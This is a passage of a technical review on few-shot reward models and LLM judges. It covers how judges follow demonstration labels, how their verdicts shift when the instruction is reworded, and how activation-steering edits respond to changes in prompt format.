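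The results with four demonstrations matter most to the editor. With that many, the full version of ICRM had an error of 0.24, barely better than the Bradley–Terry scorer's 0.25. ICRM can follow a mixture of preferences mainly when it is given more examples than the editor has.

### How training could explain the difference

The Bradley–Terry result helps reconcile ICRM with the low flip rates. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with a Bradley–Terry loss and four demonstrations. Hong and colleagues did much the same with a larger model, which also followed the labels poorly. The two teams' results are therefore closer than they look from the figures of 14% and 89%. Those figures also measure different things, since the flip rate leaves out predictions that were wrong to begin with.

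The training data probably mattered too. ICRM trained only once on each of its roughly 65,000 cases, so memorizing a case would not have helped it later. The scorers with low flip rates trained on far fewer cases, and their accuracy on those cases suggests that they memorized many of them. ICRM also trained with between 1 and 16 demonstrations instead of always four, which may have encouraged it to combine evidence from several pairs.

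Other work also supports the view that a model has to learn to use preference labels. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which any candidate answer could be the best, depending on the user's past feedback. Models without special training struggled to infer preferences from this feedback. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better, and the researchers call fine-tuning "almost necessary".

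However, this explanation leaves it unclear why ICRM followed reversed labels in testing. Its training data came from a general collection of preferences, and Hong and colleagues describe no reversed labels in it. A model could have done well on such data by learning one general standard and ignoring the demonstrations. By contrast, the scorers on UF-P-2 needed the labels to identify the type of user, yet they didn't learn to use them.

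The penalty may be part of the explanation. A Bradley–Terry loss can widen the gap in score between a generally good answer and a bad one until a few demonstrations can't overcome it. The penalty limits this gap, which could make it easier for the labels to change the ranking. ICRM's theory doesn't establish this, because it covers overconfidence, not how a model uses labels. The two sets of experiments also differ in model size, number of demonstrations and kind of preference, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

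### When most of the examples are positive

A model can also learn something from the labels other than the preference they express. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tests whether a judge becomes more lenient when most of its examples show accepted answers. A frozen model answered questions about videos, and Llama-3.1-8B judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The judge's prompt contained four examples with "Yes" or "No" verdicts.

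The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's examples. For each of two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, two people independently judged 200 answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The table gives the percentage of answers accepted.

| Judge's examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (one set) | 55.5 | 61.5 |
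| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (another set) | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human verdict | 56.5 | 63.5 |

The judge accepted far more answers than people did when it was given three accepted examples, but three rejected examples didn't make it stricter. The extra acceptances were mostly mistakes. On NExT-QA, the lenient judge accepted 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected, compared with 33 when most of the examples were rejections. Its agreement with people was no better than when the examples were balanced.

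Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased toward answering "Yes", so accepted examples reinforce this bias, while rejected examples must first overcome it. They didn't record the probabilities that would test this. The balanced results on NExT-QA also fit the explanation poorly, because the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did.

The evidence for the asymmetry comes from only one skewed set in each direction. The set with three accepted examples also had a different mix of question types, so the labels may not explain the whole jump. The researchers also cite a test with a single example, in which accepted examples produced higher average acceptance rates than rejected ones, by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA. But each average covers only two examples, and on NExT-QA one of the accepted examples gave a slightly lower rate than one of the rejected ones.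 Changing the example moved the acceptance rate on NExT-QA by as much as 18 points.

This is a good reason for the editor to include rejected summaries among the examples when asking a judge to evaluate one summary at a time. People often choose good answers as examples, which could make a judge lenient without teaching it the standard. More summaries would then pass a fixed cutoff, even if their ranking stayed the same. Preference pairs contain both a winner and a loser, though the winners could still appear mostly in position A. The study didn't test judges that compare two answers.

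### What these tests would show about activation edits

No one has published a flip rate, a test with graded mixtures of labels or a test of label balance for Activation RM. The July 2025 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports only accuracy. The closest experiment is by Bigelow and colleagues, who combined steering with swapped-label demonstrations, but for sentiment classification rather than reward modeling.

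It's hard to predict how reversing the labels would affect Activation RM. If the prompts used to record activations contain no solved examples, the averaged activations don't depend on the labels, and reversing the labels can change only which attention heads receive those averages. If the prompts do contain solved examples, the averages depend on how well the model uses the labels in those examples, a weakness that demonstrations share.

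Some indirect evidence suggests that the labels affect the edit. On the length set of PreferenceHack, Qwen almost always chose the long summary when it had no examples, and the edit raised its accuracy to 78.37%. An edit that merely disrupted the model's preference for length would bring accuracy to about 50%. Only the labels indicated that short summaries should win, so a score this far above 50% is hard to explain without them. LLaVA's 49.24% on the same set could come from disruption alone. A reversal test would be especially useful on LLaVA because it could show whether the edit had learned a weak preference for brevity or none at all.

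## How prompted judges respond to rewording

To see how much rewording affects a judge, an editor can ask it "Is this summary brief enough?" and "Does this summary meet the standard for brevity?" about the same 100 summaries and count how many verdicts match.

That count alone doesn't show the effect of rewording, because a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and even when they don't, small numerical differences between runs can change the output. Suppose the two questions give matching verdicts on 80 summaries. If asking the first question twice gives 99 matches, rewording removed 19. If asking it twice gives only 81, rewording removed one, and nearly all the disagreement is noise. A better measure is the agreement between two wordings minus the judge's agreement with itself on an identical prompt.

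### How noise hides the effect of wording

Even this measure can mislead when a judge is noisy. Suppose a judge is certain about 80 of the 100 summaries. For the other 20, it always answers "Yes" to the first question and "No" to the second. Its answers match on all 100 summaries when the same question is repeated, but on only 80 when the question is reworded, so rewording reduces the number of matches by 20.

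Suppose the same judge is less consistent and answers "Yes" to those 20 summaries 80% of the time with the first wording and 20% with the second. On average, its answers match on 93.6 summaries when the wording is repeated and on 86.4 when it changes. The loss is only 7.2, even though the wording still determines which answer is more likely for all 20.

If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of "Yes" under the two wordings, the expected loss for one summary is

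$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2\big]-\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

Half the first bracket is the judge's agreement with itself when the wording stays the same, averaged over the two wordings. The second bracket is its agreement between the two wordings. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 0.36 per summary, or 7.2 over 20 summaries.

A model's temperature setting controls how random its choices are. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured how lowering it affects a judge. They split the chance that two verdicts on the same pair of answers disagree into parts due to wording, the order of the answers, the combination of the two, and randomness between calls. For Qwen3.6-27B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the random part from 35.4 to 0.6 percentage points but raised the part due to wording from 1.1 to 5.4.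 The part due to wording rose less for Gemma4-31B, and both results held up on new items and new wordings. A user who sets the temperature to 0 gets repeatable verdicts, but some of them may result from the chosen wording.

### JudgeSense

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges from six providers, comparing how well each judge's answers agreed across two wordings of an instruction with how well they agreed when the same wording was repeated. Its benchmark has 880 human-labeled items in four tasks, in which the judge checks whether a statement is true, rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages, or picks the better of two chatbot answers. Each item has two of the five instructions written for its task. For example, one instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate". Each judge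 received both instructions twice, almost always at temperature 0.

| Task | Items | Judges in the average | Agreement lost to rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating coherence | 250 | 19 | 18.1 |
| Checking facts | 250 | 24 | 5.7 |
| Picking the better answer | 130 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Picking the more relevant passage | 250 | 24 | 3.4 |

The averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task, because noise could hide the effect of wording. Including them lowers the loss on coherence to 15.8 points and changes the other losses by half a point or less.

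The researchers treated 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. They counted each developer, rather than each model, as an independent piece of evidence because models from one developer may share weaknesses. On that basis, the losses on coherence and facts are clearly larger than 2 points, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether the losses on the other two tasks are. The editor's pairs most resemble the choice between two chatbot answers, where rewording changed about one extra verdict in 22.

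Coherence is the least stable task largely because it has five possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, about 1.3 times the loss on facts. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one point. The judges were also poor at this task. The best judge matched the human rating 45.2% of the time, compared with 34.8% for always answering 4.

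A choice between two answers can hide instability for the same reason. If a new wording lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, the verdict stays the same, but a score based on that probability changes. JudgeSense compares only verdicts, so it could underestimate the effect of wording on scores.

Model size didn't predict stability. On facts, the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points, respectively. On relevance, the 14-billion model lost 0.4 points and the 32-billion model lost 3.6. Some newer models did well. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points, compared with 29.8 for an older Gemini Flash model. But Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, lost 33.0, and the researchers didn't control for differences in size or training. They tested mostly small and mid-sized models, and none from OpenAI.

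### The same judge inside an agent harness

Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that handles a model's prompts and settings. The harness sent items in batches of 50 and didn't let the researchers set the temperature.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Agreement with itself (%) | Agreement across wordings (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, called directly | 99.8 | 79.2 | 20.6 |
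| Coherence, in the harness | 68.4 | 56.0 | 12.4 |
| Facts, called directly | 100.0 | 95.6 | 4.4 |
| Facts, in the harness | 91.0 | 90.0 | 1.0 |

Both kinds of agreement fell in the harness, but the judge's agreement with itself fell further, as in the example of the noisy judge. The loss alone therefore makes the judge appear more stable there. This is one model in one harness, but it's a good reason to report self-agreement alongside the loss and to test a judge in the software that will run it.

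### Whether two wordings mean the same thing

JudgeSense would overstate the losses if some of its paired instructions ask for slightly different judgments. The researchers checked that each pair asks for the same set of answers and doesn't reverse the question, but no independent person or model assessed whether the 40 pairs are equivalent.

They had reason to be careful about reversed questions, because an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, included an instruction that asked whether a response contained errors. A "Yes" to that instruction meant the opposite of a "Yes" to the others, so a judge that answered both kinds correctly seemed to contradict itself.

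In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate whether pairs of instructions set the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The researchers then gave five judges five wordings each and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa averaged 0.40 across eight kinds of judgment, compared with 0.89 when the judges received the same prompt five times. Ten human annotators working from the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

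These results also show that verdicts can be unstable even when there are only two possible answers. Kappa was between 0.26 and 0.39 for yes-or-no questions about dialogue, such as whether a reply was interesting, but 0.69 for 1-to-5 ratings of whether an answer was supported by evidence. Kappa can be low partly because nearly all the answers are the same, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the editor may get steadier verdicts by asking whether a summary leaves out background than by asking whether it is "brief enough".

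Rewording changed many verdicts without making the judges much better or worse overall. On three datasets with human ratings, the judge's correlation with those ratings differed by at most 0.02 between the default wording and the best one. Someone who checks only that correlation could therefore miss the changed verdicts.

### Five changed verdicts out of 20

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports that a second prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. The test used ten questions, each with two competing answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged every pair 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

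Five out of 20 is weak evidence for any particular rate. If the 20 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 47%. But both judges saw the same ten questions, so the cases aren't independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger. The comparison also used only one pair of prompts, and the second added step-by-step instructions, so the two differed in more than phrasing.

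Some of the five changes could be noise. Even with an identical prompt, a judge that prefers one answer 55% of the time will produce opposite majorities in two sets of 20 verdicts about 30% of the time. Yagubyan doesn't report how often the majority changed between two sets with the same prompt. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, which makes changes more likely than in ordinary use. The study shows that a majority verdict can differ between prompts, but JudgeSense is a much better guide to how often rewording matters.

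### When rigid scoring is to blame

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have exaggerated how sensitive language models are to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The traditional method used fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or extracting the answer from a set position in the text. The other method used a language model to decide whether each answer matched the correct one.

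On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model did the scoring, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Model scoring also raised the average correlation between templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. In mathematics, where the fixed rules already recognized equivalent expressions, both scoring methods gave stable rankings.

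But some individual answers changed even though accuracy was stable. People checked 50 questions from each benchmark and found that, overall, 27% were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others. Such changes can cancel out in an average but still affect individual rewards.

The study by Hua and colleagues supports using a model as a judge, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdicts stay consistent when its instructions are reworded. The researchers reworded the questions given to the models under test and kept the judge's instructions essentially fixed. Their judge also compared each response with the correct answer, which is easier than deciding whether a summary suits an editor.

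Their criticism could still apply to tests of judges. JudgeSense counts a reply that its program can't read as a disagreement, even if a person would understand it. On the relevance task, the program couldn't read 22.4% of Claude Sonnet's replies, but the average excludes that judge because its self-agreement was too low. On coherence, less than 1% of any judge's replies were unreadable, so rigid scoring can't explain the 18-point loss on that task.

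### Whether demonstrations steady a judge

Demonstrations might make an instruction's exact phrasing matter less, because they show what the task is. Studies of ordinary question answering support this. *POSIX* (2024) found that one example made models much less sensitive to changes in the prompt, while a second or third added little. *ProSA* (2024) tested up to seven examples and found that larger models benefited more from the extra ones. On one benchmark, sensitivity fell even though accuracy barely improved.

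In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models. They measured how much combinations of words in a question contributed to a model's output, and how those contributions changed when the prompt template changed. Many contributions changed even when the answer stayed the same. Examples in the prompt made the contributions more stable, mainly for combinations of only a few words.

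These results come from multiple-choice questions with correct answers, so they may not carry over to judging. Feng and colleagues ran the closest test on a judge, comparing sets of six prompts for a Qwen judge on 152 items. Replacing a set of paraphrased instructions with a set that used examples reduced disagreement due to the prompt from 0.34 to 0.01 percentage points, but disagreement due to answer order rose from 9.8 to 16.7 points.

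For this judge, the examples nearly eliminated an already tiny effect and worsened a much larger one. When the researchers combined four verdicts, two in each order, 36.9% of the votes tied with examples and 27.9% without. With ties counted as failures, accuracy was 6.4 points lower with examples. Settling ties by a coin toss reduced the difference to 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This was an exploratory comparison on one judge, and the two sets may have differed in more than the presence of examples.

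The choice of demonstrations adds another source of variation. The 18-point spread that Ahmad and colleagues found came from prompts with a single example. With four examples, the spread was only 4.2 points on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA, excluding the example set in which most answers were accepted. The model that answered the questions also received the same examples, so not all of the variation came from the judge.

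Testing only one example can make demonstrations look far more useful than they are. On NExT-QA, the first example Ahmad and colleagues drew raised the score by 16.1 points over a prompt without examples, but the average gain over five draws was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance. They recommend reporting results over at least four draws. They also cite a 2022 study, using models that are now old, in which reordering the same examples changed accuracy by up to 30 points.

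More examples don't always make a better judge. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether judges can stand in for human annotators, tried zero to 15 random examples on five datasets. Adding examples had mixed effects, and results usually changed little after three to five, but two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 on one dataset. Choosing relevant examples may matter more. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a comparison of seven ways to select examples for judging search results. The results favored using many examples from the same query, but the comparison covered only one small Llama model. For the editor, the equivalent would be examples from the same kind of article.

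None of these experiments tested a judge on several wordings with several sets of demonstrations each, repeating every prompt. An experiment that did so would show whether four demonstrations remove more variation than they add.

### Averaging over several wordings

A user can reduce the influence of any one phrasing by asking the question in several ways and combining the answers. Subasic and colleagues tried this with five wordings on three datasets. The table gives the correlation with human ratings.

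| Dataset | Default wording | Average of five wordings | Verdict shared by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The average is the fairer comparison with a single wording, even though the last column has the best results. The method in the last column gives no verdict when no rating gets more than half the votes, which happened in about 41% of cases across the study's tasks with more than two possible ratings. The cases it does decide are probably easier.

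Some of the benefit of averaging across five wordings may come from combining five whole-number ratings into a finer score, which can correlate better with human ratings. A judge that scores by token probabilities might gain less, because its scores are already fine-grained. Subasic and colleagues didn't compare five wordings with five repeats of the same wording at a higher temperature, so the benefit of varying the wording remains uncertain.

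Using five wordings takes five times as many calls as using one. To reduce this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict when one verdict is enough. They report an average of about two calls per case while keeping 86% of the decisions made with all five wordings. But their calculation assumes that the first verdict is always the one most wordings would give. On scales with more than two ratings, this held only 44% of the time, and the classifier's error rates then imply about three calls per case. The classifier also needed about 370,000 training cases, far more than an editor could supply.

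Repeating a prompt and taking the majority verdict reduces noise, but it doesn't correct for wording that consistently favors one answer, because all the verdicts could share that bias. In Yagubyan's main experiment, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 with 95% probability, on average. For the least consistent questions, even 15 verdicts matched it with only 90% probability.

Varying the order of the answers should usually take priority over varying the wording. In Feng and colleagues' Qwen judge at temperature 0, order accounted for 17.8 points of disagreement and wording for 5.4. In the Gemma judge, the figures were 6.3 and 3.3. With four verdicts, accuracy was similar whether they used two wordings in both orders or four wordings split between the orders.

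If the editor uses five wordings of the instruction and shows each pair in both orders, the judge gives ten verdicts per pair. With four demonstrations of about 1,300 tokens each and a new case of similar length, those ten verdicts require processing about 63,000 tokens. Putting the demonstrations before the instruction lets the system process them once and reuse the result, which reduces the total to about 18,000.

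ICRM has no written instruction that could be reworded, but its output could still change if the labels "Chosen" and "Rejected" or the layout around them changed. Hong and colleagues don't report testing this.

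## How edited models respond to rewording and format changes

An edited judge's scores can depend on the wording of two prompts, the one used to produce the activations and the one that asks for a verdict. Suppose someone makes an edit using the question "Does this response meet the standard for brevity?" and a colleague later uses that edit in a tool that asks "Is this summary brief enough?" The inserted average activations still come from the first question, while the unedited heads respond to the second.

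An edit could make the judge more or less sensitive to a change in wording or format. In the earlier example with two attention heads, head 1 represented the standard and head 2 represented the summary. If rewording the question moves head 1's output from −0.1 to 0.2, the unedited model's probability of "Yes" for summary A rises from 44% to 62%. The edited model's probability stays at 88% because the edit overwrites head 1's output. But if the rewording lowers head 2's output for A from 0.5 to 0.3, the edited model's probability falls to 77%.

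A format change could weaken an edit's effect more than rewording would, because an edit that works by making "Yes" more likely helps little when the answer must be "A" or "B".

### Two ways to choose attention heads

*Causality ≠ Invariance*, from February 2026, tests how much a vector depends on the format of the prompts used to produce it. The paper covers seven relations between words, or "concepts": opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appears in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. The researchers ran 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total, on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

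The researchers chose attention heads in two ways. One was the causal test that Todd and colleagues used for function vectors, which inserts a head's average output into prompts with corrupted examples. Todd and colleagues measured the effect of this insertion only on open-ended English prompts, but the researchers averaged it over all three formats.

The researchers used the other method, representational similarity analysis, to look for heads that represent a concept consistently. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They marked a pair 1 if its prompts shared a concept and 0 if they didn't. Then they calculated the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

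This example uses four prompts: one open-ended and one multiple-choice prompt about opposites, and one of each about plurals. The table gives made-up similarities for all six pairs of prompts in two heads.

| Pairs of prompts | Mark | Head that follows format | Head that follows concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different format (2 pairs) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Different concept, same format (2 pairs) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
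| Different concept and format (2 pairs) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rank correlation with the marks | | −0.5 | 1 |

The researchers added up the outputs of the highest-ranked heads from each method, which gave function vectors for the causal heads and what the paper calls concept vectors for the consistent heads.

The two methods mostly selected different heads, but in similar layers. Depending on the model, zero to four heads were in the top 20 for both methods. The two rankings aren't fully independent, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 of the 1,024 heads were in the top 100 for both, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

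### What nearly orthogonal vectors can share

Function vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to zero when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, even though they covered all seven concepts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept but also contained some information about format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a type of question.

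The function vectors still grouped by format when the model answered multiple-choice questions with one of the listed words instead of a letter, so the letters don't explain the separation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* concludes that a function vector represents something like "opposites in multiple-choice format" rather than opposites in general.

Nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a component. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, and that different parts are all at right angles to each other. Two vectors with the same format but different concepts then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, or 0.9, while two with the same concept but different formats have a similarity of 1/10, or 0.1. Adding either vector from the second pair moves the activations equally far in the concept's direction. This simplified example isn't from the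 paper, but it roughly reproduces the measured pattern. It shows why two vectors can point in very different directions and still have the same effect on a given judgment, as long as the format part doesn't interfere.

### Steering the answer to "salty"

The researchers then tested whether the format part interferes. They gave each model three examples of one concept, such as opposites, followed by two English-to-French translations and a new word. Without steering, the models tended to continue translating. The researchers tried to make the models return to the first concept by adding a vector at the last token.

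For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the largest increase in probability after adding a vector for opposites.

| Prompts used to make the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
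| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French words, including "su" and "dou", probably from "sucré" and "doux". The function vector from multiple-choice prompts promoted the bracket that comes before an answer letter. In a judge, promoting tokens from the wrong language or format could make the verdict unreadable or shift probability away from both "Yes" and "No".

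The pattern seen with "salty" also appeared more broadly. Function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, but they often lost much of it when the formats differed, especially if the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects that were more consistent across formats. In a test with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples promoted the Spanish opposite, which suggests that their effect adapted to the language of the prompt.

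Strong steering may have exaggerated the format problem. In this model, the researchers added each vector at ten times its original size, which enlarges any format part along with the concept part. They also took the average outputs of single heads and inserted them, at normal size, into corrupted prompts of another format. With averages from multiple-choice prompts inserted into open-ended English prompts, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the opposite direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. So the causal heads' outputs can help across formats, though more in one direction than the other.

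The paper also measures consistency by comparing the model's full set of next-word probabilities after steering with vectors from different formats. Concept vectors produced more similar probabilities. Part of this advantage could come from their weaker effect, since two vectors that did nothing would produce identical probabilities. The results for "salty" are better evidence because the concept vectors had a large effect there.

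Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept, so they seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already sets up but not to introduce one. This is a serious limitation for an edited judge, because the editor's prompt would contain a written question and no examples. A question that mentions brevity might be enough for a concept vector to work, but this is a guess, since the experiments used only solved examples.

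### Seven kinds of training prompt

In other experiments, steering seemed less dependent on the prompt. For the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) made vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old model. One behavior was a preference for small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. Each vector was the average difference between activations for prompts that fit the behavior and prompts that didn't.

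The training prompts could include the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five solved examples. They needed at least one of these to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, which left seven combinations. Braun trained each vector on 250 pairs of prompts and tested it on 500 other questions, always in the same format.

For a given behavior, the cosine similarity between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this variation probably comes from where the activation was recorded. When the prompt includes the answer, the model is about to produce whatever follows it. Otherwise, the model is about to choose an answer.

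Despite these differences, all seven kinds of prompt raised the average log odds of the answer that fit the behavior, and none was clearly best. The effect depended more on the behavior than on the kind of prompt. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one kind were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 between many pairs of kinds. The average increase in log odds was between 2.12 and 3.15 for the six easiest behaviors, while the average effect for the six hardest was negative with some kinds of prompt.

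Results for individual questions were much less consistent. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering moved 29% to 43% of answers in the wrong direction, which conflicts with the Bayesian account's assumption that steering has the same effect on every input. Different vectors also tended to help on different questions. The question-by-question effects of vectors made with five examples and nothing else were negatively correlated with those of many other vectors.

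Two edits with the same average effect could therefore give the editor quite different verdicts. If each edit improves the scores of 70 out of 100 summaries and worsens the other 30, as few as 40 scores may improve under both edits. Each of the remaining 60 would improve under one edit and worsen under the other.

Instructions also made the vectors more stable. When the prompts included an instruction but not the answer, vectors from only ten pairs were very similar to those from 500, but they didn't steer better. They may have been stable partly because the instructions added similar text to every pair, in which case the vectors would also reflect the wording of the instructions.

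Braun changed only the prompts used to make the vectors, and notes that using a single test format may have favored vectors made from prompts similar to that format. The thesis also cites Tan and colleagues, who had found that steering often generalizes poorly when the prompt changes at inference.

### Paraphrased instructions at the time of use

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) kept the vector fixed and changed the prompt it was used with. The task was to judge whether a conclusion follows logically from two premises. Models often get this wrong when an invalid argument has a believable conclusion or a valid one has an absurd conclusion.

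The researchers made the vector by averaging a model's activations on arguments it had judged correctly and subtracting the average for those it had judged incorrectly. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding this vector at the best strength raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6%. It also reduced the content effect from 44.0 points to 6.4. The content effect combines the accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones.

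The researchers then used GPT-4.5 to paraphrase the original instruction and to write new ones based on five questions with their answers. For each test question, they picked a version at random and added the vector they had made with the original prompt. Steering remained effective overall in Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Some versions also changed the layout slightly, by numbering the premises or ending with different words, such as "The conclusion is" or "The argument is logically". The changed endings made the test somewhat harder, because the researchers added the vector at the last token. But the possible answers were still "valid" and "invalid".

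This test is the closest of these to the colleague's reworded question, but its results leave out some of what the editor would need to know. Picking a version at random for each question produces a single average across versions, so steering could fail with one version and still look effective overall. The main measure, accuracy divided by content effect, also changes sharply with small differences in the content effect when that effect is small. For Qwen2.5 7B with the original prompt, steering raised this ratio from 16 to 94, mostly by reducing the content effect from 5.4 points to 1.0. If the content effect had been 2.0 points, the ratio would have been only 45.

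The best steering strength also changed with the wording, so a user who tunes it for one wording may lose some of the benefit with another.

Changing the task had less predictable effects than rewording the instruction. On ProntoQA, a test of reasoning from several premises, the same kind of vector raised accuracy by 4.0 points in the Llama model and 2.8 in the Qwen model but lowered it by 10.0 in the Gemma model.

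### How far the results agree

The three sets of experiments changed different parts of the process and measured different outcomes.

| Source | Prompts that made the vector | Prompt at use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causality ≠ Invariance* | Different format or language | Fixed | Function vectors changed direction and often lost their effect |
| Braun | With or without an instruction, examples and the answer | Fixed | Vectors changed direction, but their average effects were similar |
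| Valentino and colleagues | Fixed | Reworded, with small layout changes | The average effect remained |

These results are compatible if rewording preserves most of a vector's effect but changing the kind of answer does not. Braun's results also show that two vectors can point in very different directions and still have similar average effects. None of the three sources shows that individual verdicts stay the same.

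How the researchers computed the vectors may explain some of the remaining difference. Both Braun and Valentino and colleagues subtracted one average from another, which removes whatever the two groups of prompts have in common, including most of the format. In the simplified example with parts of length 3 and 1, subtracting the vector for plurals from the vector for opposites in the same format would remove the format part completely. A function vector is a sum of averages with nothing subtracted, so it keeps the format part. Repeating the "salty" test with differences instead of sums would help check this explanation.

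### What this suggests for Activation RM

The July 2025 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports no test of rewording. Its references include reWordBench, a benchmark that tests reward models on transformed inputs, but it gives no results on that benchmark. The abstract of the July 2026 version doesn't mention wording either.

Any conclusion about how Activation RM responds to rewording is an inference from other methods and tasks. The main concern is that it inserts average activations without subtracting anything, so they still include the template's contribution, as function vectors do.

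Another reason is that its search for heads uses only one template, so a head that helps only with that template looks just as good as one that would help with any wording. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, the heads with the largest causal effects carried a lot of information about format, even though the researchers had averaged those effects over three formats.

If this inference is right, Activation RM should work best when the question matches the one that produced the edit. A paraphrase that still asks for "Yes" or "No" might reduce performance only a little, but applying an edit produced by a comparison of two summaries to a question about one could reduce it a lot. Activation RM may still have fewer problems than function vectors, because it replaces heads' outputs at their normal size, whereas the "salty" test added vectors at ten times their normal size. The replaced outputs also stay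 the same when the wording changes.

Two changes might make an edit less dependent on wording. The search could use a different phrasing at each step to favor heads that work with all of them. The user could also average the activations over several phrasings or formats. In the simplified example, averaging over nine formats would shrink the format part from length 3 to length 1, the same length as the concept part. This assumes that the nine format parts have nothing in common. An average over very different formats also might not work well for any of them. Until someone tests these ideas on a judge, the safest approach is to store the exact template with the edit and make a new edit whenever the template changes.

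### Designing a direct test

A direct test would vary the wording used to produce the edit separately from the wording used to query the edited model. Suppose the test gave these percentages of correct verdicts for two equivalent questions.

| | Used with question 1 | Used with question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit made with question 1 | 80 | 70 |
| Edit made with question 2 | 68 | 79 |

The second row shows that question 2 works almost as well as question 1 when the edit matches, so its lower accuracy in the first row comes mostly from the mismatch. Accuracy averages 79.5% with matching questions and 69% with different ones, a drop of 10.5 points. The remedy would be to make a new edit for question 2 rather than avoid the question.

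Prompted judges should face the same test, since their demonstrations can also phrase the question differently from the new case. Both methods would need the same model and the same labeled pairs, and any pairs used to choose heads should count toward the edit's total. Twelve pairs would match the smallest published test of Activation RM, and four would match what the editor has. Repeating the comparison with several random draws of examples would keep one lucky set from deciding the result.

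The test should cover several criteria, including at least one that runs against the model's existing bias, such as brevity for a model that scores long summaries higher. Independent readers should confirm that the reworded questions mean the same as the originals. Format changes need a separate comparison.

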